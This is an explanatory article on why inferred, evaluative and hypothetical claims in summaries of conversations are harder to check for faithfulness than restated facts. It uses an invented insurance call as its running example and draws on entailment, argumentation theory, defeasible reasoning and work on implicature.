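# Why inferred claims in dialogue are harder to check for faithfulness than restated facts

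## How a statement is checked against a conversation

A faithfulness check tests whether a given text supports a statement. Developers run these checks on chatbots and automatic summarisers to catch hallucinations, which are output that nothing in the source material supports. The source material, called the *context*, may be a conversation transcript, a document supplied to the chatbot, or both. Most checks work on *claims*, which are single checkable assertions taken from a longer text, because one reply or summary often mixes supported and unsupported claims.

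### Faithfulness and truth

A claim is faithful if its context supports it, whether or not it is true in the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination, illustrates the difference with a made-up document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful. Mars would have been a faithful answer, though false. Judging truth requires an outside authority on the facts, which can be hard to define or controversial, while judging faithfulness requires only the context.

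Researchers have not always distinguished factuality from faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) records that some measured "factuality" against world knowledge and others against the source text, which in the second case makes it a synonym of faithfulness. Current instructions can still confuse the two. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for evaluating question-answering systems in companies, includes a prompt that tells a judging model to assess faithfulness by grounding in the retrieved evidence, not by correctness, but also to mark common knowledge as supported. In *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues count a summary as a hallucination because it describes water as odorless, while the source passage asserts that water has a smell. A judge following the common-knowledge rule could mark that description as supported.

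Clinical notes routinely contain claims that may be true but that the transcript of the visit does not support. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates these claims in therapists' notes from those the transcript entails. Therapists base the unsupported claims on handling the patient, measurements, the chart or clinical judgement.

### Replies and summaries

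Faithfulness checks on dialogue come in two settings. In one, the statement being checked is a chatbot's reply. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) used an older set of conversations in which one person, the "wizard", answers another's questions with the help of a Wikipedia snippet. Only 20.9% of the wizards' replies were faithful to the snippet. One wizard, asked "Do you surf?" and given a snippet describing the sport, replied with enthusiasm about riding waves. Paid workers rewrote such replies to keep to the snippet.

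Designers disagree about which contexts count when checking a reply. Dziri and colleagues measure support against the snippet alone. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) tests models on the same dataset with a judge prompt that accepts a fact from either the snippet or the earlier dialogue. A reply that reminds users of something they mentioned three turns ago passes under the second rule but fails under the first, so faithfulness scores from the two are not comparable. For voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) accepts a wider range of sources, namely tool responses (such as database look-up results), the user's words, the agent's instructions and the system context.

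In the other setting, the statement is about a conversation, as in meeting summaries, call records and clinical notes, and the context is the transcript. In *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), professional linguistic annotators judged 3,966 summary sentences against transcripts of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a clinical example of an error such a check should catch. The doctor and patient refer to the drug only as "the new medication", but the note says the patient takes 50 mg of amitriptyline nightly. The drug's name and dose appear nowhere in the transcript, and a clinician reading the note would take them as fact.

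### One conversation and five claims

An invented telephone call will serve as the running example. A customer tells a health insurer's agent, "My daughter sees Dr. Lee. Does the Plus plan cover him?" The agent answers, "Yes, from March." The customer replies, "Then switch me over. This is the third time I've called about it." Someone then writes a summary of the call, and it contains these five claims:

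| Claim | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Restatement | Plus covers Dr. Lee from March. |
| B | Inference | The customer switched so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee. |
| C | Evaluation | The customer was frustrated. |
| D | Hypothetical conclusion | Without that cover the customer would not have switched. |
| E | Unsupported | The customer switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus. |

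For simplicity, asking to switch counts as switching. A *restatement* repeats what the context contains, in the same or other words. Claims B, C and D are *inferential claims*, which are conclusions that a reader draws from the context. B is an inference about a motive, C is an *evaluation* that characterises someone, and D is a *hypothetical conclusion* about what would have happened under another condition. Claim E also gives a motive and uses the same names as B, but nothing in the call points to a recommendation.

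If the agent had the date wrong, claim A would be false but still faithful to the call. The agent's "Yes, from March" is evidence when we check the summary. If the agent is a chatbot, that reply is itself a statement to check against the insurer's list of covered doctors.

### Two definitions of support

Dziri and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of entailment. Let K be the set of facts available to the speaker at a given turn, and let u be the utterance. Then u is faithful if and only if one or more facts in K together entail it. Formally, K must have a non-empty subset Γ such that Γ ⊨ u, which means that u is true in every possible situation where everything in Γ is true.

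The looser standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources, goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to P, s". *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a trained checker, uses nearly the same test, counting a claim as faithful if a generic reader would affirm that it is true according to the document.

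A reader has to know what a statement means before checking it. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". Out of context, "he" could be anyone. The dialogue history shows that the reply means Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released, and the source must support that full proposition. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the release, November 1968, but not his age, so the reader has to subtract. This scheme uses the history to interpret the reply and the source to support it, which is clearer than letting either one support any fact.

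Entailment is a relation between sentences, and a conclusion that is very likely but could be wrong is not entailed. The attributable standard is a prediction about whether readers would accept a claim, and whoever runs the check decides how confident those readers must be. Claim A passes both tests and claim E fails both. Claim C fails entailment because a cheerful person can also call three times, but it could pass the attributable standard because many readers would accept "according to the call, the customer was frustrated".

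In practice the standards differ less than their wording suggests. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly and to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. Dziri and colleagues examined by hand how replies in their dataset rework the source, and found that some use inference. One of their examples goes from "She finished some of her work" to "She did not finish all of her work". A person who finished everything has also finished some of it, so the first sentence does not entail the second, and a reply that relies on this inference fails their own formal definition. About a quarter of the replies they examined use rewriting patterns that involve some kind of inference, strict deductions included. Tang and colleagues informally call a summary sentence consistent if the document "stated or implied" it, which leaves the annotator to decide how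 much a document can imply.

### The usual check

Most checkers split the text into claims, search the context for evidence on each one, compare the claim with the evidence, and give a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) uses the same function for this comparison in summaries, retrieval systems and document-grounded dialogue. The function, M(D, c), returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not. The model produces a score, and a threshold, 0.5 by default, turns the score into a verdict. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim. For clinical notes, *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) first extracts a list of facts from the transcript, then classifies the note's claims against it. The final result is usually the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable ones. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) writes this fraction with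 an explicit symbol for the support rule and cautions that the formula specifies a target but does not validate any grader.

The summary's score depends heavily on that rule, even when the call and the five claims stay the same. A checker that accepts only restatements passes claim A alone, so the summary scores 1/5, or 0.2. If the checker also accepts reasonable inferences, evaluations and hypotheticals, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The prompt in *WinSyn* allows half credit for partial support, and if a judge gave that to B, C and D, the score would be (1 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.5. Some studies don't use a fraction. Tang and colleagues count a summary as consistent only if every sentence in it is consistent, so claim E alone would make this one inconsistent.

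### How researchers score a checker

To find out whether a checker works, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that people gave to the same claims. Suppose that people label 100 claims and find 20 of them unsupported, while the checker flags 15 as unsupported:

| | People: unsupported | People: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 10 | 5 |
| Checker passes the claim | 10 | 75 |

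*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 10 out of 15, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57, and it is low whenever either is low. Computing F1 for the supported claims gives 0.91, and averaging the two F1 scores gives a *macro-F1* of 0.74. Si and colleagues report their results in this form.

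*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* compares an AI-written note with a clinician's note of the same visit. It calculates precision over the claims in the AI note, which average 36.9, and recall over those in the clinician's note, which average 19.1. Low recall in this study therefore means that the AI note omitted claims the clinician's note contained, not that hallucinations were missed.

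The checker in the table agrees with people on 85 claims out of 100, but a checker that passed every claim would agree on 80. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the success rates on unsupported and supported claims. Here those rates are 50% and 94%, so the balanced accuracy is 72%. Chance level is 50%, which a checker would get by tossing a coin or by passing every claim (0% on unsupported claims and 100% on supported ones). The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested reached about 58%, but they chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the figure describes how 2024 detectors perform on hard cases.

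*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of labels after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the observed agreement is 0.85. If the checker and the people had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "unsupported" 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the time and on "supported" 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the time, or 0.71 in total. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers mostly use kappa to compare two human annotators, or a model with itself. High agreement does not imply correct labels, because a model can repeat the same mistakes. Tang and colleagues ran GPT-4, then a leading model, three times over the interview summaries and found a kappa of 0.96 between runs, but the model's balanced accuracy on sentences about the interviews' main topics was only 64.9%.

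These figures are all averages over whatever claims are in the test set. If the ten unsupported claims the checker missed were all invented motives like claim E, a reader could not tell from the 72% or the 0.48. Tang and colleagues address this by computing recall separately for each type of error. They cannot do the same for precision, because the checkers they tested do not predict the type of error.

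## How restatements, inferences, evaluations and hypothetical conclusions differ

A single exchange in the insurance call is enough to check claim A in the summary, but claims B, C and D also depend on assumptions that neither speaker states.

| Kind of claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Restatement | A passage that means the same |
| Inference | Evidence, a background assumption that links it to the claim, and nothing elsewhere in the context that breaks the link |
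| Evaluation | The same as an inference, plus a standard for applying the word |
| Hypothetical conclusion | The same as an inference, plus a view of what else would have changed |

### Restatements

A passage can mean the same as a claim without sharing its wording. Claim A, "Plus covers Dr. Lee from March", does not appear in the call as a sentence. The agent says only "Yes, from March", and the reader takes the plan and the doctor from the customer's question. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) call this support *explicit entailment*. It relies on what the words mean, through links such as synonyms and paraphrase, and on how expressions such as "him" refer to earlier text.

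If someone doubts claim A, the summary's writer can point to the two-line exchange. If the summary had given the date as May, the same lines would show the error. Neither check requires an opinion about how customers usually behave.

### Warrants

Claim B, that the customer switched so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee, needs such an opinion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the structure of this kind of argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains it with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject, and the evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* connecting the two is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the warrant holds only "generally", the conclusion needs a qualifier such as "presumably". The warrant also has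 exceptions, since Harry's parents may have been foreigners or Harry may have become an American.

The evidence for claim B is that the daughter sees Dr. Lee and that the customer asked whether Plus covers him, then asked to switch after hearing that it does. The warrant is roughly that people who ask about a doctor and then switch usually want to keep that doctor. Claim E, that Dr. Lee recommended Plus, also gives a motive, but it would need a warrant such as "people who ask whether a plan covers a doctor are usually acting on that doctor's advice". Few readers would accept that warrant, so E is an invention rather than a reasonable inference like B.

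Two people can agree about everything in a transcript and still disagree about a claim. One reason *GroundWork* (2026), which uses Toulmin's model to connect human and machine reasoning, gives for separating the parts of an argument is that a reader may accept the evidence and question only the warrant.

A checker that looks only for relevant evidence will miss whether that evidence justifies the claim. In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) make this point about peer reviews of scientific papers. An existing measure gave a review credit for each claim that came with evidence, whether or not the evidence justified it. For example, a reviewer might recommend rejection because many studies have already examined the topic. That reason supports the recommendation only if papers on well-studied topics deserve rejection, which is debatable. Mori and colleagues had one language model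 write the warrant, the unstated assumption linking the evidence to the claim, and another rate its plausibility from 1 to 4. They then weighted each claim by the rating.

Their results are less convincing than the argument. On 50 reviews rated by people for how well they were substantiated, the share of claims with evidence had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings, and weighting by warrant plausibility raised this to 0.69. Replacing the plausibility ratings with random numbers typically gave 0.68. On a second set of 509 reviews, the correlation was 0.18 with the real plausibility ratings and 0.09 with random ones, so the real ratings carried a little information there. The method also gives full credit when the model fails to produce an acceptable warrant after three attempts, which could benefit a claim with badly matched evidence.

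Writing a warrant down is hard for people too. Mori and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants GPT-4 wrote and 45.5% of those that people wrote.

### Deductive and defeasible inference

Some inferences are *deductive*, meaning that the claim is true whenever the context is true. If a customer says "This is the third time I've called about it", then the customer has called about it before. George Harrison's age when his album came out can be calculated from his birth date and the release date. If Anne is one of Jack's sisters and all Jack's sisters have red hair, then Anne has red hair.

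An inference is *defeasible* when its premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but could be true while the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such an argument as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Claim B is defeasible because everything said in the call could be true and the customer could still have switched to save money. According to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), defeasible inferences range from weak to strong, whereas deductive ones are either valid or invalid.

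A change of tense can turn a restatement into an inference. Toulmin pointed out that if someone checked the sisters' hair some time ago, the conclusion about Anne's hair today is only presumptive, because she may have dyed it since. Similarly, writing "The patient takes ibuprofen daily" in a medical summary based on last year's visit means assuming that nothing has changed.

The strict definition of faithfulness requires entailment, so it rules out every defeasible inference, however strong, because its conclusion could be false even when the facts are true. "The customer cared whether Plus covered Dr. Lee" fails along with claim B, since a customer could conceivably ask out of idle curiosity.

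Adding the warrant to the facts does not solve this. If everyone who asks about a doctor and then switches did so to keep the doctor, the call would entail claim B, but that rule is false. The true version, with "usually" in it, does not entail anything about this customer. Listing all the exceptions does not work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that for scientific laws that allow exceptions, a full list would be unmanageable, and nobody has yet met or imagined some of the exceptions.

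Two people can apply the strict rule without first agreeing on how customers or patients usually behave, and the rule keeps any plausible guess about a drug or a dose out of a medical record. But B and E get the same verdict, so the score no longer separates a sensible reading of the call from a fabrication.

### Defeaters

A *defeater* is further information that removes or weakens the support for an inference. Deductive conclusions have none, because adding premises never invalidates them. Logicians call this property monotonicity and write it as "if Γ ⊨ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p", where Γ is the original set of premises and Δ is any set of additions. Defeasible support lacks this property. A checker can therefore stop reading at the first passage that guarantees a deductive claim, but for claim B it also has to consider the rest of the conversation, because a remark ten minutes later may undo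 the inference.

Common designs implicitly rely on monotonicity, meaning that adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. Dziri and colleagues require only that some subset of the available facts entails the reply, which is enough when monotonicity holds. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim if any one of several documents supports it. With defeasible claims, these rules can accept a false conclusion, since one document may support a motive that another disproves.

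The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. If a wall looks red and someone then learns that the lamps in the room are red, the wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer shows that it is. These extra turns, all spoken by the customer, would have such effects on claims B and C:

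| Effect of the turn | Claim B: switched to keep Dr. Lee | Claim C: was frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens | "She's seen him since she was a baby and I won't move her." | "Every time, someone promises to fix it and nobody does." |
| Rebuts | "She's changing doctors anyway. I just want the lower premium." | "It's no bother, I like talking to you people." |
| Undercuts | "My employer makes me ask about every doctor we use." | "The first two times I had to hang up because the doorbell rang." |

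After the turn about the employer, the question about cover is no longer evidence that the customer wants to keep Dr. Lee, although they still may. Similarly, once we know that a customer hung up twice to answer the door, the number of calls is a poor sign of frustration, although the customer could still be frustrated.

Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues turned this idea into a test for language models in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an update, and the model must classify the update as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), which uses the test, illustrates defeasible inference with a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. A reader may infer that they are having a work meeting, then drop that inference on learning that they are toddlers.

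In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the test to see whether models' probability estimates move in the right direction. On the part built from image captions, two general models with no training for the task ranked the alternatives correctly in 77.2% and 75.3% of cases. A model that Wang and colleagues trained partly on such rankings reached 88.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the general models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, could often recognise a defeater. Checking a transcript is harder in one respect, because the test supplies the update, whereas the checker of a long call has to notice that a remark about a doorbell bears on a claim about frustration.

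### Support as a probability

Since defeasible support comes in degrees, a probability can represent it. Let K be the context, W the reader's background knowledge about the world, c the claim and τ a threshold. The context supports the claim if

P(c | K, W) ≥ τ.

Warrants belong to W, and defeaters are the parts of K that lower the probability. Wang and colleagues train models to estimate almost the same quantity, the probability of a proposition given a text. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) applies the idea to video and sound and describes it as extending the usual entailment labels to a continuous scale.

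If the context entails a claim, that claim has probability 1 given the context, so the strict definition corresponds roughly to a threshold of τ = 1. The looser, attributable standard allows a lower τ, and human raters may each use a different threshold.

Claim C shows how the probability moves, using numbers invented for illustration. Suppose 30% of the insurer's callers are frustrated, and frustrated callers are seven times as likely as others to mention a third call. The odds of frustration start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by seven gives odds of 3, which is a probability of 0.75. If the strengthening turn in the table is six times as likely from a frustrated caller, the odds rise to 18 and the probability to 0.95. If the rebutting turn is a twelfth as likely from a frustrated caller, the odds fall from 3 to 0.25 and the probability to 0.20. The undercutting turn cancels the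 factor of seven and returns the probability to 0.30, where it stood before the customer mentioned the calls. With τ = 0.7, claim C passes on the original call and fails after either the rebutting or the undercutting turn.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Wang and colleagues warn that people's probability estimates are often subjective and noisy, and that language models asked for a probability tend to repeat a few common values, such as 10% and 75%. If a model gives 75% whenever it finds a claim fairly likely, moving the threshold τ from 0.7 to 0.8 could reverse many verdicts. The score that a checker such as *MiniCheck* compares with its threshold can be treated as a probability only if, for example, about 70% of the claims that score 0.7 turn out to be supported.

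The formula also accepts claims unrelated to the context. "Dr. Lee went to medical school" is almost certain for anyone who knows what doctors are, so it passes any reasonable threshold, although the call gives no information about his training beyond his title. To exclude such claims, a check must also require that the context make the claim noticeably more likely than background knowledge alone does. The *WinSyn* prompt omits this requirement and instructs its judge to mark common knowledge as supported.

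### Several steps in a row

Claim B rests on at least three unstated steps. The customer wants the daughter to stay with Dr. Lee, expects the old plan to put that at risk, and is not switching for another reason such as price. Suppose, again for illustration, that each step has a probability of 0.9 and that the steps are independent. The probability that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

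or about 0.73. A checker that set τ at 0.75 and tested the steps one at a time would pass all three, yet together they fall short. Seven such steps would leave 0.48, which is worse than even odds.

Steps are independent if learning that one holds does not change the probability of the others. Independence is doubtful here, because a customer who expects to lose the doctor is less likely to be switching for the price. Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right result if each 0.9 is the probability that a step holds given that the earlier steps hold.

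If the three figures are separate estimates and their relationship is unknown, the chain's probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The upper limit applies when the steps all hold or all fail together. The lower limit follows from a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). It states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Three premises with an uncertainty of 0.1 each therefore give the conclusion an uncertainty of at most 0.3. Assuming independence overstates the probability of a three-step chain by at most 0.03. For seven steps, the lower limit is 0.3, while independence gives 0.48.

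### Evaluations

Claim C is also hard to check because readers can disagree about how annoyed someone must be to count as frustrated, and more evidence would not remove that disagreement. Suppose annoyance is measured from 0 to 10, and two readers of the call agree that there is a 0.9 probability that the customer was at 4 or above and a 0.2 probability that the customer was at 7 or above. The first reader calls people frustrated at 4 or above, and the second at 7 or above. The first therefore gives claim C a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.2, even though they agree about what the customer felt. If the customer then reported being "at about a 5", the first reader would become surer that claim C is true and the second surer that it is false.

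An evaluation thus involves two cut-offs. The standard is how much annoyance the word "frustrated" requires, and τ is how sure a reader must be that the customer was at least that annoyed. A single verdict of "unsupported" does not show which cut-off the claim failed to meet.

Toulmin argued that standards of assessment depend on the setting. In mathematics, a thing is possible if it involves no contradiction. By that test, President Eisenhower could have played for the United States in the Davis Cup, but nobody choosing a tennis team would have called him a possible player. As Verheij explains, Toulmin also held that what justifies a warrant varies by field. Biological classification supports the rule that a whale is a mammal, while nationality law supports the rule about the nationality of people born in Bermuda.

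Evaluations in a call summary often have no agreed source of this kind. The agent's three-word answer is efficient by one standard and curt by another. An organisation can supply its own source. If the insurer's guidelines say that any customer who mentions a repeat call counts as frustrated, claim C follows because the customer belongs to that group, and no one has to judge the customer's mood. This makes verdicts consistent, but the cheerful customer who enjoys the calls also counts as frustrated, and the summary would mislead a reader who has never seen the guidelines.

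### Hypothetical conclusions

Claim D is that the customer would not have switched without cover for Dr. Lee. The call in which the agent answers "no" never took place, so no transcript could contain it. A reader has to work out how that call would have gone.

Anyone who does so must assume that no unknown factor would have interfered, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumption of a closed world. For claim D, this means assuming that no other benefit of Plus would have been enough by itself to make the customer switch, and that nothing outside the call would have forced the customer to. Knowing the customer's true motive doesn't settle whether claim D is true. Suppose the customer had added, "I'm doing this for Dr. Lee, but my employer is dropping the old plan next month, so I'd have ended up on Plus anyway." Claim D would then be false, even though claim B would be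 almost certain.

The probability formula needs adjusting here because K contains the agent's "yes", which contradicts "Plus does not cover Dr. Lee". Before adding that statement to K, the reader must remove the agent's answer and whatever followed from it, including the request to switch. The transcript does not mark which parts depended on the answer, so two careful readers may remove different parts.

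A speaker can make a hypothetical conclusion easier to check by saying what they would do. If the customer says "If you didn't cover him, I'd stay where I am", "The customer said they would stay without that cover" is a restatement. Claim D is still a forecast of what the customer would have done, but the customer's statement is good evidence for it. Other hypothetical conclusions can be deduced from a rule in the context. For example, cover for Dr. Lee starts in March, so it would not have applied to a visit in February.

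Statements with "if" can also suggest a connection that does not exist. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) tests language models on 144 conditional statements, including "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The study distinguishes how probable the second part is, given the first, from how acceptable the whole sentence is. Mark's television probably works whatever he is wearing, so the probability is high, but the sentence is odd because the socks are irrelevant. A summary of the insurance call might read "If the customer pays by card, Plus will cover Dr. Lee from March". A checker that measures only the probability of cover would pass it, but a reader could conclude that the method of payment matters.

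### Implied entailment

Researchers who build entailment tests often divide claims by whether the reader must do more than understand the words. Havaldar and colleagues define an *implied entailment* as one that needs an additional mental step, such as reasoning logically, applying world knowledge, understanding how conversation works or interpreting a figure of speech. In one of their examples, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag. Alex curses himself for forgetting and says that he needs to buy one. The explicit entailment is that Alex needs to buy a bag, and the implied one is that the shop does not give bags away.

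This category includes both deductive and defeasible inferences. Harrison's age is an implied entailment because working it out takes a subtraction, and the result is certain. The conclusion about free bags is also an implied entailment, but it could be wrong, since the shop might hand out free paper bags that are too flimsy for Alex's groceries. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they merge distinctions drawn in pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words mean. Their implied category includes both what a speaker suggests without saying it and logical consequences that go beyond the explicit meaning. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a study of how deceptive evidence misleads language models, uses a similar category. A prompt in the study tells GPT-5 to label evidence as indirect support whenever "some reasoning or inference is required", which also covers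 both arithmetic and guesswork.

Havaldar and colleagues require that an entailed claim be "definitely correct" given the text, but their own examples do not always meet that condition. In one, Jeanette tries many times to settle a noise problem with her neighbour and then reluctantly files a complaint. The implied entailment is that she thinks bad neighbours should answer for their disruptive behaviour, but she might only want to sleep. Havaldar and colleagues accept that implications are subjective and that an implied entailment may follow for some readers and not for others. In practice, an implied entailment is a claim that most readers would accept, so a model trained on such labels learns to label claims as entailed even when they are not certain.

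### Hard restatements and easy inferences

Inferential claims tend to be harder to check than restatements, but there are many exceptions. Suppose the agent had said, "There's no plan except Basic that doesn't cover him." The claim "Every plan other than Basic covers Dr. Lee" only repeats this, yet a reader has to untangle two negatives and an exception to see it. Restatements can also be hard to check in a long conversation. If the agent says "March" at the start of an hour-long call and "Sorry, I misread that, it's April" near the end, a checker that stops at the first matching passage will approve a date that the agent has withdrawn. The claim still meets the formal definition, because the withdrawn statement remains in the transcript and entails it.

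If a parent calls at three in the morning, crying, and asks whether a child's fever is dangerous, hardly anyone would dispute the claim "The parent was worried," even though it is both an inference and an evaluation.

Havaldar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how often hard cases are explicit. They trained a classifier to tell explicit from implied entailments and applied it to four standard datasets. Annotators who reviewed its labels agreed with 92% of them. In three of the datasets, between 3.7% and 9.3% of the entailments were implied. In the fourth, Adversarial NLI, whose creators collected examples that defeated existing models, the figure was 15.7%, and it rose as the examples became more difficult. Still, about 84% of the entailments in that dataset were explicit.

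## What speakers leave unsaid in conversation

People in conversation leave out much of what a document would spell out, because the other person already knows it, can see it or can ask. Someone who reads the transcript later has to infer what was left out. Claims about a conversation therefore tend to need more inference than claims about a document, and some of the evidence may lie outside the transcript.

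### What both speakers already know

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, and that cooperative speakers follow a few general maxims. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gives his maxim of quantity as "be as informative as required (but not overly so)". In the insurance call, the customer follows it by saying "Then switch me over" without naming the old plan or the new one. But in "This is the third time I've called about it", "it" could be Dr. Lee's cover, the switch or some earlier mistake. The agent may know which from notes on the account, but an outsider can't tell from the transcript.

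Listeners also use the maxim to draw conclusions, called *implicatures*, that the speaker never states. The words "from March" would be pointless if Plus already covered Dr. Lee, so the customer will conclude that it doesn't cover him yet. The agent could still cancel that conclusion without contradiction by adding "or sooner, if his paperwork comes through".

Grice's maxim of relation, to say what is relevant, has a similar effect. *What do We Know about Conversation Participants* (Zhang and Chai, 2009) gives an example in which a speaker mentions that a friend had made buffalo chili about a week before they went to see a film. The speaker never mentions eating it, but a listener may infer it because the chili would otherwise seem irrelevant. Some annotators accepted the claim "A ate some buffalo chili" and others did not. Researchers who study dialogue summaries call such a plausible detail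 a *circumstantial inference*.

### Answers that depend on their questions

Spoken answers are often fragments. In another of Zhang and Chai's examples, A asks where B was born, and B replies "Up in Person Country". The exchange supports the claim that B was born there, but not that B lives there. If A had asked where B lives, the same reply would support the second claim instead.

Claim A in the running example, "Plus covers Dr. Lee from March", has the same structure, although it is only a restatement:

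| Part of claim A | Where the reader finds it |
|---|---|
| Plus | The customer's question |
| covers | The customer's question, which the agent's "Yes" turns into a statement |
| Dr. Lee | The customer's first sentence, by way of "him" |
| from March | The agent's answer |

Most of the claim's words come from the customer, who was asking whether it was true. A checker that compares the claim with one turn at a time will find either the customer's question, which is not an assertion, or the reply "Yes, from March", which is unclear without the question.

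If the agent had replied "He joins our network in March", claim A would be an inference. It would assume that Plus covers every doctor in the network, and it would no longer hold if a speaker later said that Plus uses a smaller network. So whether a claim counts as a restatement can depend on how the other speaker phrased an answer.

### Indirect answers

A friend who replies "I'm too tired" to "Do you want to go out tonight?" almost certainly means no. The friend gives only a reason, and the listener infers the answer. That inference can be cancelled, because the friend could continue, "but I promised Sam, so let's go."

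Indirect answers to yes/no questions are common. *I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) cites early work in which they made up 13% of answers to such questions in face-to-face and telephone conversations. It also reports that only 53% of 6,327 replies in film dialogue contained a direct word such as "yes", "no" or "maybe". *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) cites a study in which 77% of five-minute phone calls included at least one indirect answer to a yes/no question. A summary of an ordinary call will therefore often have to interpret an indirect answer.

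Louis and colleagues built a dataset called Circa to study how well models interpret indirect answers to yes/no questions. Crowd workers wrote questions for ten everyday situations, such as talking to a friend about food. Other workers answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words, and five more people judged how the questioner would take each answer. The dataset has 34,268 question-answer pairs. Given eight labels to choose from, all five judges agreed on 49% of the pairs. Agreement rose to 71% when the researchers merged the uncertain labels with the definite ones, for example "probably no" with "no".

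The meaning of some answers depends on the question. "Dinner would be lovely" accepts an invitation to dinner but turns down one to lunch. BERT, an early language model, reached 81.7% accuracy on the merged labels when trained on answers alone and 87.8% when trained on questions and answers together. An entailment model with no training on Circa scored only 28.9%, below the 49.3% from always answering "yes". Louis and colleagues counted its "neutral" predictions as "in the middle", a label that fits under 3% of the pairs, so nearly all of those predictions were marked wrong.

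Merging the labels also hides a mistake that matters for faithfulness. One person was asked "Have you ever bought a romance novel?" and answered "I prefer to read horror books." The judges took this as "probably no", but the best model labelled it "no". That model's F1 for "probably no" was only 0.18 when the labels were kept separate. A summary that says "She has never bought a romance novel" overstates the evidence in the same way, and training on merged labels does not teach a checker to catch this.

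More recent tests suggest the problem persists. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a speaker had implied a given statement. On short constructed exchanges, some from Circa, people were right 91% of the time and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, was right 81% of the time. On excerpts from real phone calls, people scored 78% and the best model scored 60%, while every other model in the main comparison did worse than guessing. There were only 50 of these excerpts, however, and stronger models have appeared since. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models came closer to human interpretations than smaller ones.

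Human judgments are an uncertain standard here too. Winkler and colleagues had two experts label 100 indirect answers from film and television subtitles using six categories, and the experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.53. Restricting the comparison to "yes" and "no" raised it to 0.70. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write its own English exchanges and label them. An expert agreed with 65 of the 100 labels checked. A second expert might have agreed with the model on some of the other 35.

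### Who said what, and over how many turns

Zhang and Chai (2010), in *Towards Conversation Entailment*, give an example in which the evidence is split between turns. Speaker B says that B's mother was very independent, "still had her own little house", and was still driving. Speaker A says "Yeah", and B finishes the sentence with "at age eighty-three". Zhang and Chai count "B's mother is eighty-three" as supported and "B is eighty-three" as unsupported. Every content word of the unsupported claim is in the conversation, and B says "eighty-three". To reject the claim, a checker has to join the two halves of B's sentence across the interruption and connect the age to the mother.

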